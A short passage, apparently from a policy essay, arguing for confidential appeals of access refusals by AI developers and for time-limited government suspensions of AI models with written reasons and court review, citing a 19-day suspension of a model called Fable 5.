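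Appeals needn't take much staff time. In the earlier example of 10,000 applicants, strict reviewers refused 1,017 people, nearly all of them honest. If half appealed and each case took two hours, one person could hear all the appeals in about six months. A developer may not want to tell a rejected applicant which warning sign it noticed, since this would help attackers hide it. But the developer could show the evidence in confidence to an outside reviewer, who could overturn a bad decision without revealing how the checks work.

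Governments would still need a way to act quickly in an emergency. Despite its criticism, the Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, and it wants Congress to require disclosure and access to the courts when that happens. A law could let officials suspend a model for 30 days if they gave the developer written reasons immediately and asked a judge for any extension. The government could still have kept Fable 5 offline for 19 days under such a law, but Anthropic would have known on the first evening what it had to fix or dispute.
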